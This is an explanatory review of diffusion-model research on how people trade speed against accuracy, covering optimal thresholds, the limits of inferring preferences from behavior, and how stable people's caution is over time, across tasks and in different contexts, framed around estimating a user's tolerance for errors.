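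More often, researchers pay for each correct answer and fix the length of the session. The best threshold is then the one that maximizes the *reward rate*, the number of correct answers per unit of time:

reward rate = P(correct) / (mean response time + gap before the next question)

The implicit price of an error here is the average time between correct answers, because an error loses the person one reward and they usually need that long to earn another. If the experimenter also imposes a timeout after errors, the price rises by the length of the timeout. *Optimal or not; depends on the task* used a timeout of 1.8 seconds.

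Suppose the next question comes one second after each response, the drift rate is 1 and the non-decision time is 0.3 seconds. The best threshold is then 0.97, which earns the person a correct answer every 2.1 seconds. Putting 0.97 into the price formula also gives 2.1 seconds. A person with a threshold of 1.4 would be too cautious in this test, because that threshold implies a price of 3.3 seconds per error. If the next question came after 1.9 seconds, 1.4 would be the best threshold.

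### People start out too cautious

Most people begin with thresholds that are too high. In *Acquisition of decision making criteria*, Balci, Simen and colleagues (2010) describe an earlier single-session experiment in which 70% of participants failed to find the best balance between speed and accuracy, and the majority gathered more evidence than they needed. To test whether long training would correct this, they had seventeen adults judge whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right, in 13 to 15 daily one-hour sessions. Participants earned two cents for a correct answer and lost nothing for an error, and the next cloud appeared about a second later. In each five-minute block, 0%, 4%, 8%, 16% or 32% of the dots moved together.

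The participants were too slow at first. Over about five sessions they sped up without becoming less accurate, because their thresholds fell while their drift rates rose. In sessions 10 to 13, their decision times were statistically indistinguishable from the best ones on the three easiest levels, but still too slow on the two hardest. When 0% of the dots moved together, there was no shared direction to detect and the best policy was to guess immediately, but nobody had told the participants that such blocks existed.

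Starns and Ratcliff reported in 2010 that people moved toward the best threshold with practice, and that older adults stayed further from it than younger ones. Feedback speeds this up. People can get close to the best threshold within an hour when an experimenter regularly tells them how fast and accurate they have been and whether to speed up or slow down.

An assistant will often meet a user at the start of this process, when the user has not practiced that kind of question and has had no feedback about whether they are taking too long. If the assistant applied the formula then, it would probably overestimate the price the user puts on an error.

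Even the practiced participants' results are weaker confirmation than they appear. These participants earned about 98% of the maximum possible reward on the three easiest levels, but a person can earn nearly the maximum with a threshold that is far from optimal. In the example with the one-second gap, a person whose threshold is 1.4 instead of the optimal 0.97 loses only 2.5% of their reward, but the price inferred from that threshold is nearly 60% too high. People have little reason to correct a mistake that reduces their reward so little, and an assistant that treats the threshold as a deliberate choice will magnify the mistake.

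The participants also seem to have used much the same threshold on all three easier levels, although the evidence for this was mixed. Balci and colleagues calculated that they lost almost nothing by doing so, and it saved them from working out how hard each block was. But an assistant that applied the formula to each level separately would conclude that the price of an error changed with the difficulty. In the table above, a constant threshold of 1.4 gives prices from 2.7 to 5.8 seconds.

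### A mistake or a taste?

The cautious participants may have valued being right enough to give up a few cents for it, in which case their caution was not a mistake. In Bohil and Maddox's *On the generality of optimal versus objective classifier feedback effects*, participants sorted items into categories that paid different amounts. Their instructions were to maximize reward, but they gave accuracy more weight than that goal justified. Maddox and Bohil had earlier suggested that people may care more about being accurate than about modest rewards. They also noted that feedback about being right or wrong is often more noticeable than feedback about money. If that explains the behavior, it is closer to an oversight than a preference.

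Balci and colleagues tested the idea by adding an extra penalty for errors to the reward rate and estimating how large it had to be to explain each person's behavior. The penalty shrank over the sessions, and by the end it was not significantly different from zero. This makes explanations such as confusion about the task more plausible, but the penalty could still have reflected a taste for accuracy that wore off within a couple of weeks, since being right about moving dots may matter less on the tenth day than on the first. Participants may also have looked at the dots for longer in the early sessions to learn how hard the task was, which could have improved their later earnings.

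For a person who doesn't know the best threshold, being somewhat too cautious can also be sensible. Bogacz and colleagues proved that a threshold set too high always loses less reward than one set too low by the same amount. In the one-second example, a threshold 0.43 too high loses 2.5% of the reward and one 0.43 too low loses 3.6%. To see whether uncertainty played a part, Balci and colleagues asked their participants to reproduce a one-second interval many times. Those whose timing varied more were further from the best trade-off, and timing variability alone accounted for 45% of the differences between people. Adding the penalty for errors raised this to 88%, but the increase is hard to interpret because the researchers had calculated the penalty from the same deviations it was supposed to explain.

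*Time-varying decision boundaries* points out that researchers often just ask participants to be as fast and accurate as possible, without saying how much an error should count. Some participants may favor accuracy, and others may try to finish early. The same is true of nearly everything people do with an assistant, since nobody has told them how much a mistake should count.

### Why more behavior doesn't settle it

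Here are three people with a drift rate of 1 and a threshold of 1.4:

| Price of an error to the person | Best threshold | Mistake in setting it | Threshold used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 s | 0.97 | 0.43 too high | 1.4 |
| 3.3 s | 1.40 | none | 1.4 |
| 5.6 s | 2.00 | 0.60 too low | 1.4 |

If their non-decision times are also equal, all three are right equally often and have the same distribution of response times. Observing a million more decisions would make the estimate of the threshold very precise but leave the price as uncertain as before.

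Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a much more general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They treat behavior as the result of an unknown reward function, which describes what a person wants, and an unknown planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. For any reward function, some planner produces exactly the observed behavior, because a planner can produce the same actions whatever the reward function is. So even knowing what someone would do in every possible situation isn't enough to determine what they want.

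Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest combination that fits the behavior doesn't help, because some absurd combinations are about as simple as any. In one, the person is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what they do. In another, the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. In a third, the person wants the opposite of what the first person wants and always picks the worst action for getting it. Specifying each one takes only a description of the behavior and a few extra lines.

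Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, give the example of a ship's captain who would most like to reach port A, worth 10 points. A steering error on the direct route could take the ship into dangerous water, worth −100. The captain knows that tired people make such errors and heads for port B, worth 5, by a route with more room. An observer who assumes perfect steering will never infer the captain's real preferences, however many voyages they watch, because a captain who steered perfectly and had those preferences would sail to A. An observer with a good model of the steering errors can at least keep the real preferences among the possibilities.

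Inference is still possible. People routinely work out each other's preferences because they share assumptions about what mistakes look like. If someone clicks "Delete", swears and clicks "Undo", we conclude that the deletion was a mistake, not that they wanted to delete and restore the file. The theorem means that such assumptions must come from a source other than the behavior itself.

Changing the situation can also rule out some explanations, if we assume that people respond sensibly to the change. For instance, when the gap between questions gets longer, a person with a fixed price of an error should keep the same threshold, while someone maximizing their reward rate should raise it because each correct answer now takes longer to earn.

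### Estimating goals and thinking together

An observer who has to assume something about how people fall short could assume that they stop thinking too early. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) proposes a way to estimate what people want and how much they think at the same time. The more common Boltzmann model assumes that people choose with some randomness but pick better options more often. It has trouble explaining a person who takes the better of two exits when the route to it is obvious, but takes the worse one when the route to the better exit is just as long but harder to find, because the value of each exit is the same in both cases and only the amount of thinking needed has changed.

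A *latent inference budget* is the number of steps of thinking a person does before acting, which the observer can't see and has to infer. The method works as follows:

1. The researcher picks an algorithm to stand in for the person's thinking. It must be an *anytime* algorithm, one that can stop after any number of steps and still give an answer.
2. For each situation, the computer runs the algorithm and records how likely each action is after one step, two steps and so on, up to some maximum. One long run provides the results for every shorter budget, which keeps the method affordable.
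3. Each person, or group of people, has their own distribution of budgets. The model weights the recorded probabilities by this distribution to get the overall chance of each action.
4. The computer adjusts the distributions and the estimated goals until the actions people really took are as likely as possible.

Suppose a chess player has a 20% chance of making a certain move after 1 step of search, 50% after 10 and 90% after 100, and uses these search budgets 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, respectively. The overall chance of the move is 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.18, or 43%. If the player makes the move, the probability that they searched for 100 steps rises from 20% to 42%.

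Jacob and colleagues first tried this on simulated agents in a maze with five exits, each with a different reward. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. The method recovered these budgets almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model found no significant differences between the agents. The method also predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining prediction errors to mistakes in the estimated rewards. So the method was better at recovering how far the agents looked ahead than at recovering their rewards, even though the agents planned in the way it assumed.

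The second test used 46,994 rounds of a game in which one person describes a color and another picks it out of three. A speaker who thinks about the listener might call a purple patch "blue" if one of the other patches is a more typical purple. The budget is the number of steps of such reasoning. According to the model, speakers reasoned about the listener only when the colors were hardest to tell apart. Speakers in the least successful pairs never did, while those in more successful pairs sometimes did. But the budgets barely helped with prediction. When the researchers grouped games by difficulty, the method identified the right color 82.7% of the time, slightly less often than a model with no such reasoning (83.3%).

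For chess, the budget was the number of positions a standard search program examines before it moves. The method predicted about 44.2% of human moves, compared with 42.1% for a model that imitated people without searching. The estimated budgets were larger for stronger players, for people facing stronger opponents and in games with more time on the clock. The effect of the clock is reassuring, since players with more time can think for longer. It also shows that a budget depends partly on the situation, so an assistant that saw someone play only fast games would underestimate how much they are willing to think.

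These results do not yet give a personal estimate of what a user wants. In both tests with human data, Jacob and colleagues estimated budgets for groups, such as players in the same rating band, rather than for individuals. In chess they also assumed that everyone wanted to win and learned the value of positions separately, so they only had to estimate the budgets. If people think differently from the chosen algorithm, the mismatch will distort the estimated budgets and goals.

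We also can't read the price a person puts on an error directly from their budget. Suppose that five more seconds of search would raise a player's chance of finding the right move by two percentage points. If they know this and stop anyway, they value avoiding an error at less than 250 seconds. If they stop because they don't expect more search to help, or because they are about to run out of time, we can infer much less from the budget. An assistant could still use a budget to decide how much weight to give a choice. A setting someone picked after comparing all the options is better evidence of what they want than one they picked because it was at the top of the menu.

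### Preferences in the drift rate

Economists who apply the DDM to choices without a right answer usually infer preferences from the drift rate instead, assuming that evidence builds up faster when a person likes one option much more than the other. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, tested a method of this kind on choices between rewards at different times. They fitted it to 100 choices per person and predicted another 40, with an average error rate of 6%. Using response times along with the choices made the predictions more accurate than using the choices alone, and raised the estimates of how patient people were.

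The method divides the average choice (counting one option as +1 and the other as −1) by the average response time. In the simple DDM, leaving out non-decision time, this ratio equals 2v/a. A cautious person with strong preferences can therefore have the same ratio as a hasty person with weak ones, so the method still doesn't separate caution from strength of preference.

A user's threshold needn't affect how they weigh errors against waiting. Suppose a user repeatedly chooses between a quick answer and a slower, more reliable one, and knows how the two differ. The drift rate toward the slower answer would be proportional to w times the reduction in error minus c times the extra wait. If the user's threshold were twice as high on all these choices, the estimates of w and c would both be half as large, and w/c would stay the same. The assistant could then estimate the price the user puts on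 an error without knowing how cautious they are.

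## Whether a person's threshold is stable over time and across tasks

Suppose an assistant has estimated a student's threshold from a month of true-or-false vocabulary quizzes. Even as a measure of caution alone, the estimate is useful only if it still describes her later, and preferably on other tasks too. Would she rank the same among other people on the same quiz six months from now, or on a different task? And is a threshold measured in a quiet laboratory related to how the same person answers questions on a phone at work?

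Researchers usually assess stability by correlating two sets of threshold measurements. The correlation is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 if the first measurement doesn't help predict the second. It would still be 1 if every person's threshold fell by 0.5. The other common measure, the intraclass correlation (ICC), is the share of all the variation in the measurements that comes from lasting differences between people. In its simplest form, the ICC falls when everyone's threshold shifts by the same amount. Such shifts matter for an assistant because it needs a person's actual threshold, not just their position relative to others, to work out how many extra seconds that person would accept for a more accurate answer.

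### The same task, weeks or years later

In *Retest reliability of the parameters of the Ratcliff diffusion model*, Lerche and Voss (2017) tested 105 people twice, a week apart, on recognizing words and remembering items they had seen before. Another 128 people did a priming task, in which each word follows a related or an unrelated one. In all three tasks, the thresholds from the two sessions correlated above 0.70.

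Schubert, Frischkorn and colleagues (2016) measured stability over eight months rather than a week, and found test-retest correlations of 0.20 to 0.60 for thresholds. Drift rates were somewhat more stable, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.71.

A longer study, *Stability and Change in Diffusion Model Parameters over Two Years* (von Krause, Radev and colleagues, 2021), found much more stability. It recruited 382 people in Germany, about two thirds of them aged 17 to 32 and the rest 52 to 84. They took the same tests at the start and after six, twelve and twenty-four months, making 600 decisions per session. They chose a category for each word as it appeared, for example "others" rather than "me" for "they". Thresholds from any two sessions correlated between 0.83 and 0.90. The correlation between the first and last sessions was 0.84, although people did the first in a laboratory and the last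 at home.

von Krause and colleagues suggest several reasons why their figures are higher than earlier ones. They had more decisions from each person, they used hierarchical fitting, and their participants were more varied.

More decisions reduce measurement noise, but noise is very unlikely to be the whole explanation. If thresholds differ between people with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard errors given earlier for clean data imply that two sessions of 50 decisions could correlate at up to about 0.80. The limit rises to 0.88 with 100 decisions and 0.98 with 600. A correlation of 0.20 suggests that the data were much messier than in the model, or that people's thresholds really changed. Lerche and Voss tried to separate these possibilities by comparing their real data with simulated people whose thresholds never changed. They warn that this comparison gives only a rough idea, because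 real data may contain odd responses that the simulation left out.

Hierarchical fitting helps when some people's estimates are much noisier than others', because it pulls the noisier estimates further toward the average. If it pulled everyone's by the same proportion, the correlation wouldn't change, since everyone would keep the same relative position. With 600 decisions from each person, there should be little noise left to remove.

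A more varied group raises the correlation because large differences between people are easier to measure again. Suppose a third of the participants are older and their thresholds average 0.7 higher than everyone else's. If the standard deviation within each age group is 0.4 and the correlation is 0.75, the correlation for everyone together is 0.85. When von Krause and colleagues looked at students, non-students, younger people and older people separately, the correlations were often slightly lower, so the mix of people probably raised the overall correlation a little.

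Other studies make it doubtful that long sessions and better statistics are enough. In *Self-reported impulsivity does not predict response caution*, Hedge, Powell and colleagues (2020) report ICCs between 0.39 and 0.71 for thresholds measured four weeks apart, each estimated from several hundred decisions. Their 43 participants did the flanker task and the Stroop task, in which a person names the color a word is printed in and ignores the word itself.

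Molloy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Cognitive Models Reveal Sources of Robust Individual Differences in Conflict Processing*, reanalyzed two existing datasets. In one, 150 people made about 120 decisions per session, with two to seven months between sessions. In the other, about 100 people made more than 400 decisions per session, three weeks apart. They fitted one hierarchical model to both sessions and estimated the correlation between sessions directly, so measurement noise should have made the estimate less certain but not lower. The correlations for thresholds were still between 0.23 and 0.53.

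Part of the reason may be that Molloy and colleagues used a version of the linear ballistic accumulator instead of the DDM. In that model, caution depends on the range of starting points as well as the threshold. That range was the most stable parameter in their results (0.47 to 0.74), so some of the lasting differences in caution may have appeared there rather than in the threshold.

The German study also averaged each threshold over five versions of the task, with breaks in between, so a few minutes of haste or boredom would have affected the result less. Simple measures such as a person's median response time and accuracy were about as stable as the thresholds, with correlations from 0.77 to 0.96. A correlation of 0.83 is probably near the best an assistant could achieve, and it would need long and varied sessions to do so.

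### The ranking holds while the average falls

In the same two years, the average threshold fell from 2.04 to 1.85, with most of the drop in the first six months. The average drift rate rose from 2.09 to 2.21. For a person with these averages, the formula from the previous section equates one error with 9.1 seconds at the start and 6.9 seconds at the end. If an assistant kept using the first figure, its estimate would be about a third too high after two years, even though the person's rank had hardly changed.

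Von Krause and colleagues think participants lowered their thresholds mainly because they got better at the task and noticed that they could do so without making more mistakes. This fits the earlier finding that most people begin a new task too cautiously. Participants may also have come to care less about errors, and von Krause and colleagues mention fading motivation as a possible contributor. The new finding is that participants seem to keep the lower threshold through a gap of up to a year.

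When the researchers modeled each person's change over time, they found no differences between people in how far thresholds fell, although they did find differences in how much drift rates changed. An assistant could therefore correct for practice by subtracting the same amount from each beginner's threshold. If it neither did this nor compared beginners only with other beginners, a new user with the average first-session threshold of 2.04 would look more cautious than 63% of practiced users.

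### From one task to another

The broadest comparison across tasks comes from a search for something else. Rey-Mermet, Singmann and Oberauer (2025), in *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty*, wanted to know whether attentional control, the ability to ignore distractions, is one general ability. They fitted hierarchical diffusion models to six datasets in which people did between three and eight tasks, such as the flanker and Stroop tasks. If attentional control is general, a person whose drift rate suffers little from misleading information in one task should also suffer little in the others. The correlations were mostly close to zero, and the researchers found no convincing common factor. Thresholds agreed much better:

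| Dataset | People | Tasks | Decisions per task | Correlations between thresholds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (young adults) | 120 | 8 | 223 | 0.06 to 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 2 (older adults) | 143 | 8 | 225 | −0.06 to 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 178 | 3 | 754 | 0.37 to 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 195 | 3 | 761 | 0.49 to 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 210 | 3 | 638 | 0.51 to 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 443 | 4 | 142 | 0.32 to 0.63 | 0.42 |

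Rey-Mermet and colleagues also tested whether a single factor, general caution, could explain these correlations. Where they found one, its reliability was mostly between 0.60 and 0.85. This is higher than the correlations in the table because the factor score combines all the tasks. Three tasks that correlate at 0.5 with each other give a combined score with a reliability of 3 × 0.5 / (1 + 2 × 0.5), or 0.75. Eight tasks that correlate at only 0.23 give about 0.70. For an assistant that has seen a user do only one task, the correlations in the table are the relevant figures.

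The evidence for a single factor is also weaker than it appears. A one-factor model of three tasks has three adjustable parameters and three correlations to match, so in cases like these it fits perfectly whether or not a single factor exists. Only the datasets with four or more tasks could have provided evidence against a general level of caution. The model fitted acceptably for the young adults but badly for the older ones. It also failed for the four tasks in dataset 6, though it met some of the researchers' criteria, and they got a usable factor there by leaving out one task. Nearly all the correlations are positive, so people do seem somewhat consistent in their caution across tasks, but their levels of caution on different tasks seem to be related rather than set by a single general level.

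In *Strategy and Processing Speed Eclipse Individual Differences in Control Ability*, Hedge, Powell and colleagues (2021) pooled seven datasets and found a similar pattern. According to Rey-Mermet and colleagues, the average correlation between tasks was 0.54 for thresholds, 0.32 for drift rates and 0.04 for the parameters that describe how people handle misleading information.

Molloy and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 for thresholds. They suggest that their estimates were lower partly because they allowed for measurement error. This is puzzling, because measurement error normally lowers a correlation, so allowing for it should raise the estimate. The change of model seems at least as likely a cause.

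They also point out that a low correlation between tasks can come from instability within each task. Charles Spearman's standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two tasks' reliabilities. For their measure of drift rate, this raises the correlation from 0.18 to 0.41. If thresholds have a reliability of 0.40, in the middle of the range they found, it raises the correlation between thresholds from 0.28 to 0.70.

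That figure is probably too high. The comparison used tasks from the same round of testing, so a participant in a hurry might have lowered their threshold on both, which would raise the correlation. The corrected figure also describes how people's long-run averages on two tasks are related, but an assistant with one measurement from one task can't do better than the uncorrected figure.

Most of these tasks are similar in that people press a key within about a second, usually under instructions to be both fast and accurate, and ignore some misleading feature. Molloy and colleagues also used a task with no misleading feature, in which people judged whether a grid held more or fewer than 50 asterisks. Thresholds on this task also correlated with those on the flanker task and on the Simon task, where a person must ignore which side of the screen something appears on. This is encouraging, but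 judging the number of asterisks is still very different from checking a contract or comparing two drafts of a letter.

### On a phone, during an ordinary week

Schneider, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Response times in Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA)*, applied the diffusion model to data collected outside the laboratory. They sent short surveys to the phones of 954 Americans aged 50 or over, up to six times a day for a week. Each survey asked how angry, dejected, frustrated, lonely and stressed the person felt at that moment, on a scale from 0 to 100.

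These questions have no right answers, so the researchers used a self-report variant of the model. They treated each rating as a yes or a no, depending on which half of the scale it fell in. The model assumes that people answer fastest when their feelings are clearly strong or weak, and more slowly when their feelings are in between.

The ICC for thresholds was 0.39, meaning that 39% of the variation came from lasting differences between people and 61% from changes within the same person from one survey to the next.

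This is much lower than the figures from the two-year study, but each estimate used five answers instead of 600. If the fluctuations from survey to survey are independent, averaging five surveys raises the reliability to 0.76, and averaging 30, about as many as each person completed, raises it to 0.95. So a week of brief observations can give a good measure of how cautious someone usually is that week. An assistant collecting a hundred usable decisions would do better to spread them over ten days than to ask for them all in one sitting.

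However, a person may be more or less cautious now than they are on average. Some of the 61% is noise from estimating a threshold from only five answers, but some reflects real changes in caution. The same surveys included three yes-or-no questions about stressful events, from which the researchers estimated a second threshold and drift rate. Each person's averages on the two sets of questions correlated between 0.66 and 0.77, and departures from those averages correlated between 0.37 and 0.39. Someone who was hastier than usual on the first set tended to be hastier than usual on the second set in the same survey.

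Part of this variation depended on what people were doing. While they were working, their thresholds were 0.13 standard deviations lower than at other times, and their drift rates were 0.25 lower. These changes have opposite effects on speed, so response times barely changed.

Practice had a much larger effect. Over the week, thresholds fell by about 0.8 standard deviations and drift rates rose by nearly as much. The typical time per answer dropped from 6.4 seconds in the first survey to 4.1 seconds after ten to twelve surveys.

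Because the questions had no right answers, nobody can check whether people with high thresholds answered more accurately. The phones also recorded times only in whole seconds, and those times included reading the question and moving the slider, so the data give the model little basis for separating a careful person from a slow reader. The participants also did no laboratory task for comparison. Schneider and colleagues therefore show that something like a threshold has a stable component in daily life, but not that a laboratory test would have predicted it.

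### Caution in a task and caution in life

If thresholds reflected a general trait, people with low thresholds would presumably describe themselves as impulsive. Hedge and colleagues (2020) tested this with five datasets and 296 people. Participants did quick tasks such as flanker and Stroop, then filled in a questionnaire with 59 statements, such as "I am a cautious person". The statements covered five kinds of impulsivity, including acting rashly when upset and failing to plan ahead.

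The average correlations between thresholds and the five scores were between −0.02 and −0.04. The strongest correlation compatible with the data was −0.13, for planning ahead. Unstable questionnaire scores don't explain these weak correlations, since people's scores are quite stable over three weeks (0.70 to 0.91). Unstable thresholds would weaken a real correlation, but not by much. If thresholds have a reliability of 0.5 and the questionnaire 0.8, Spearman's correction changes −0.13 to −0.21, which is still weak.

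The tasks may have been too quick. In a footnote, Lerche and Voss mention unpublished studies from their lab that also found no relationship between impulsivity and thresholds on standard fast tasks. Weak to moderate correlations appeared on harder tasks that took more than five seconds per answer. Thresholds were also somewhat related to personality in the phone surveys, which took four to six seconds per answer. People who scored one standard deviation higher on neuroticism or depression had thresholds about 0.2 standard deviations lower.

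Decisions that take several seconds are closer to what people do with an assistant, so this is worth following up. So far, the only evidence is a footnote and a survey of feelings. Hedge and colleagues knew of only one study that had compared thresholds with real-world behavior such as drug use, and in that study questionnaires predicted the behavior better than the tasks did.

### What one measurement predicts

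We can turn any of these correlations into a forecast. Suppose thresholds follow a bell curve and a user's first measurement is one standard deviation above average. If its correlation with a second measurement is r, we should expect the second to be r standard deviations above average, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²) around that value. The forecast is closer to the average than the first measurement because an unusually high result is often partly due to luck or a passing mood.

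| What the assistant wants to predict | r | Expected value | Remaining spread | Chance of being above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, up to two years later, long sessions | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Another quick task, higher estimate | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 74% |
| Another short phone survey in the same week | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 67% |
| Another quick task, lower estimate | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 61% |
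| Anything, with no measurement | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

Suppose the average threshold is 1.4, the standard deviation is 0.3 and everyone has a drift rate of 1. A user whose threshold measures 1.7 seems to treat an error as being as bad as a 4.3-second delay. If the correlation between measurements is 0.83, there is about a two-thirds chance that the equivalent delay will be between 3.6 and 4.8 seconds the next time the user is measured. If the correlation is 0.40, the two-thirds range is 2.8 to 4.7 seconds. For a user the assistant has never measured, it is 2.4 to 4.3 seconds. So at a correlation of 0.40, the measurement raises the forecast a little but leaves it nearly as uncertain as a forecast for a new user.

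An assistant that uses hierarchical fitting has to avoid correcting for measurement noise twice. The correlation between raw estimates is below 1 partly because of noise and partly because people change. Hierarchical fitting has already corrected for the noise, so the forecast should correct only for the change. In the earlier example, hierarchical fitting gave a raw estimate of 2.0 a weight of 0.8, which moved it to 1.88, or 0.48 above the group mean of 1.4. If people's true thresholds correlate at 0.85 from one season to the next, the forecast for next season is 1.4 + 0.85 × 0.48, or 1.81. Using the correlation between raw estimates, 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68, would give 1.73, which is too low.

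How a person's threshold ranks against other people's on the same task can be stable enough to use for a year or two if it is estimated from hundreds of decisions, but the assistant should expect the threshold itself to fall with practice. A threshold from one quick task is a reasonable first guess for another, but the assistant should replace it as soon as it has data from the new task. People also differ in how cautious they usually are in daily life. A week of short observations can measure this well, but a person's caution at a given moment may be quite different. It is not yet known whether a laboratory threshold predicts caution in daily life, and the results for impulsivity are a reason to doubt that it reveals much about a person's character.

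## How context moves the threshold

Someone who is usually careful may still be hasty when a meeting starts in two minutes. An assistant that estimates a person's usual threshold should therefore also estimate how far the situation can raise or lower it. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which the same people answer some questions quickly and others carefully.

### What an instruction does

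In *Slow and steady?*, Hedge, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2019) had 57 psychology students do the flanker and Stroop tasks in two sessions about four weeks apart. In each session, a third of the blocks began with an instruction to answer as quickly as possible without guessing, a third with an instruction to be accurate without losing too much speed, and a third with the standard instruction to be both fast and accurate. In speed blocks, students saw "Too slow" if a flanker response took over 500 milliseconds or a Stroop response over 600. In accuracy blocks, they saw "Incorrect" after each error.

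Each student made 576 decisions per instruction, task and session. From these, Hedge and colleagues estimated thresholds with the diffusion model for conflict tasks. Its thresholds are in different units from the ones used so far, so only their relative sizes matter here. These are the first-session results for the 47 students in the flanker analysis and the 43 in the Stroop analysis:

| Instruction | Flanker, average | Flanker, standard deviation | Stroop, average | Stroop, standard deviation |
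|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 26.0 | 12.4 | 31.4 | 13.4 |
| Standard | 46.8 | 13.5 | 62.9 | 12.8 |
| Accuracy | 64.8 | 16.4 | 71.4 | 15.0 |

Switching from speed to accuracy instructions raised the average flanker threshold by 38.8, or 2.4 times the largest standard deviation between students. A student who was two standard deviations more cautious than average under speed instructions had a threshold of about 51, well below the average of 65 under accuracy instructions.

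The time a person would give up to avoid an error also changes with instructions. Suppose a person's standard threshold is 1.4 in the units used earlier and their drift rate is 1. If their threshold changed in the same proportions as the flanker averages, it would be 0.78 under speed instructions and 1.94 under accuracy instructions, and the time they would give up to avoid an error would rise from 1.6 to 5.3 seconds. Both figures could be correct, because the instructions specified how much a mistake should matter to the students.

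People rarely get such explicit instructions in everyday situations, which may shift their thresholds less. In the phone surveys, for example, thresholds were only slightly lower while people were working.

### People adjust by different amounts

Some students changed their thresholds much more than others. The size of the change was only moderately reliable over four weeks, with an ICC of 0.50 for the flanker task and 0.40 for the Stroop task. But students who changed their thresholds more on one task also tended to change them more on the other, with correlations of 0.56 in the first session and 0.40 in the second. In a follow-up with 73 students, Hedge and colleagues replaced the Stroop task with one that involved judging which way dots were moving, and the correlation between tasks was 0.50.

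The correlation of 0.56 between the two tasks is surprisingly high. If only lasting differences between people connected the tasks, reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.40 would limit the correlation to √(0.50 × 0.40), or 0.45. With 43 students, the excess could be due to chance, or part of the adjustment could vary from day to day. A student who took "as quickly as possible" very literally in one task probably did the same in the other an hour later, but might have interpreted the instruction differently a month later. Scores on questionnaires about impulsivity, compliance and personality were not consistently related to the adjustments.

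The standard deviations also show whether the students who were most cautious under one instruction were the most cautious under the other. If thresholds under speed and accuracy instructions were unrelated, the adjustments in the flanker task would have a standard deviation of √(12.4² + 16.4²), or 20.6. The actual standard deviation was 20.5, which implies a correlation of about zero. The same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.3 for the Stroop task. Smith and Lilburn (2020), in *Vision for the blind*, found a correlation of 0.07 among 20 people who judged moving dots under both kinds of instruction.

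Noise can't explain all of this, because thresholds under each instruction had reliabilities of 0.41 to 0.53. If each student had a single level of caution that shifted up and down with the instructions, the correlations should have been around 0.5. Instead, some people seem to be consistently careful when asked to be careful, but unremarkable when asked to hurry. Thresholds correlated more strongly between instructions that were closer together, at 0.34 to 0.57 for the speed and standard instructions.

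### Rewards, penalties and deadlines

Money can change the threshold without any instruction. In *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control*, Leng, Yee and colleagues (2021) gave 32 people intervals of 8 to 12 seconds to answer as many Stroop questions as they liked. Each correct answer earned 1 or 10 cents and each error lost 1 or 10 cents, and a cue before each interval showed the amounts.

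These payments make an error equivalent to very different amounts of time. If someone answers every 0.8 seconds and is right 95% of the time, each error costs them the penalty plus the reward they would have earned for a correct answer. When a correct answer earns 10 cents and an error loses 1 cent, that cost equals what they earn in 0.9 seconds. When a correct answer earns 1 cent and an error loses 10, it equals what they earn in about 20 seconds, and anyone who is right less than 91% of the time loses money by answering.

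Larger penalties made people slower and more accurate, and raised their thresholds. Larger rewards made people faster without making them less accurate. Their thresholds fell slightly, but their drift rates rose, probably because they paid closer attention. A second experiment with 65 people gave the same pattern. An assistant that sees a user speed up should therefore not assume the user has become less careful, since they may be trying harder.

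Leng and colleagues also used each person's threshold and drift rate to infer how much rewards and penalties mattered to them. They assumed that people maximize their earnings per second minus an effort cost that grows with the square of the drift rate. The inferred weight on penalties rose when the penalty did, which is encouraging. But the weights depend on the assumption that people choose the best combination of threshold and effort, and many people start out with thresholds that are too high.

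Other experiments show that the effect of a reward depends on what earns it. Wolf and Lappe (2022), in *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy*, had 36 people look at a target while ignoring a distractor. When they could earn up to 10 euro cents, minus some for every millisecond they took, their thresholds fell and their drift rates rose. In *Incentive motivation improves numerosity discrimination*, where people compared the numbers of dots in two arrays, a reward raised both thresholds and drift rates. In *Memory for rewards guides retrieval*, an exploratory analysis of 102 people found no significant difference in threshold between items that came with 50 gems and items that came with 2,150. To predict which way higher stakes will move the threshold, an assistant also has to know whether the user stands to lose more from a mistake or from a delay.

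Under a deadline, taking longer to decide risks a penalty. In *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning*, Zhang and Rowe (2014) trained six adults to judge moving dots over six sessions of 672 decisions. In speed blocks, each person had a time limit that only the fastest 40% of their answers in an earlier accuracy block would have met. A correct answer in time earned 50 points, an error in time lost 10, and a late answer lost 20 even if it was right. A random guess made in time therefore earned 20 points on average, 40 more than a late correct answer. Accuracy blocks had no such limit, and errors lost 20 points.

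Thresholds were lower in the speed blocks throughout training. These blocks also came with the instruction "Be fast this time", so the experiment can't separate the effect of the deadline from that of the instruction. The time limit changed far more between blocks than the incentive for accuracy, which hardly changed. An error left people 60 points worse off than a correct answer in speed blocks and 70 points worse off in accuracy blocks.

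### Mistakes, tiredness and hard questions

People often slow down after a mistake. They may have raised their threshold, or the mistake may have distracted them. Only a raised threshold should make the next answer more accurate, so an assistant would need to see many errors and the answers that followed to tell the two causes apart. The effect of tiredness is just as hard to identify, because a tired person may gather evidence more slowly or settle for less of it, and practice lowers thresholds over the same hours.

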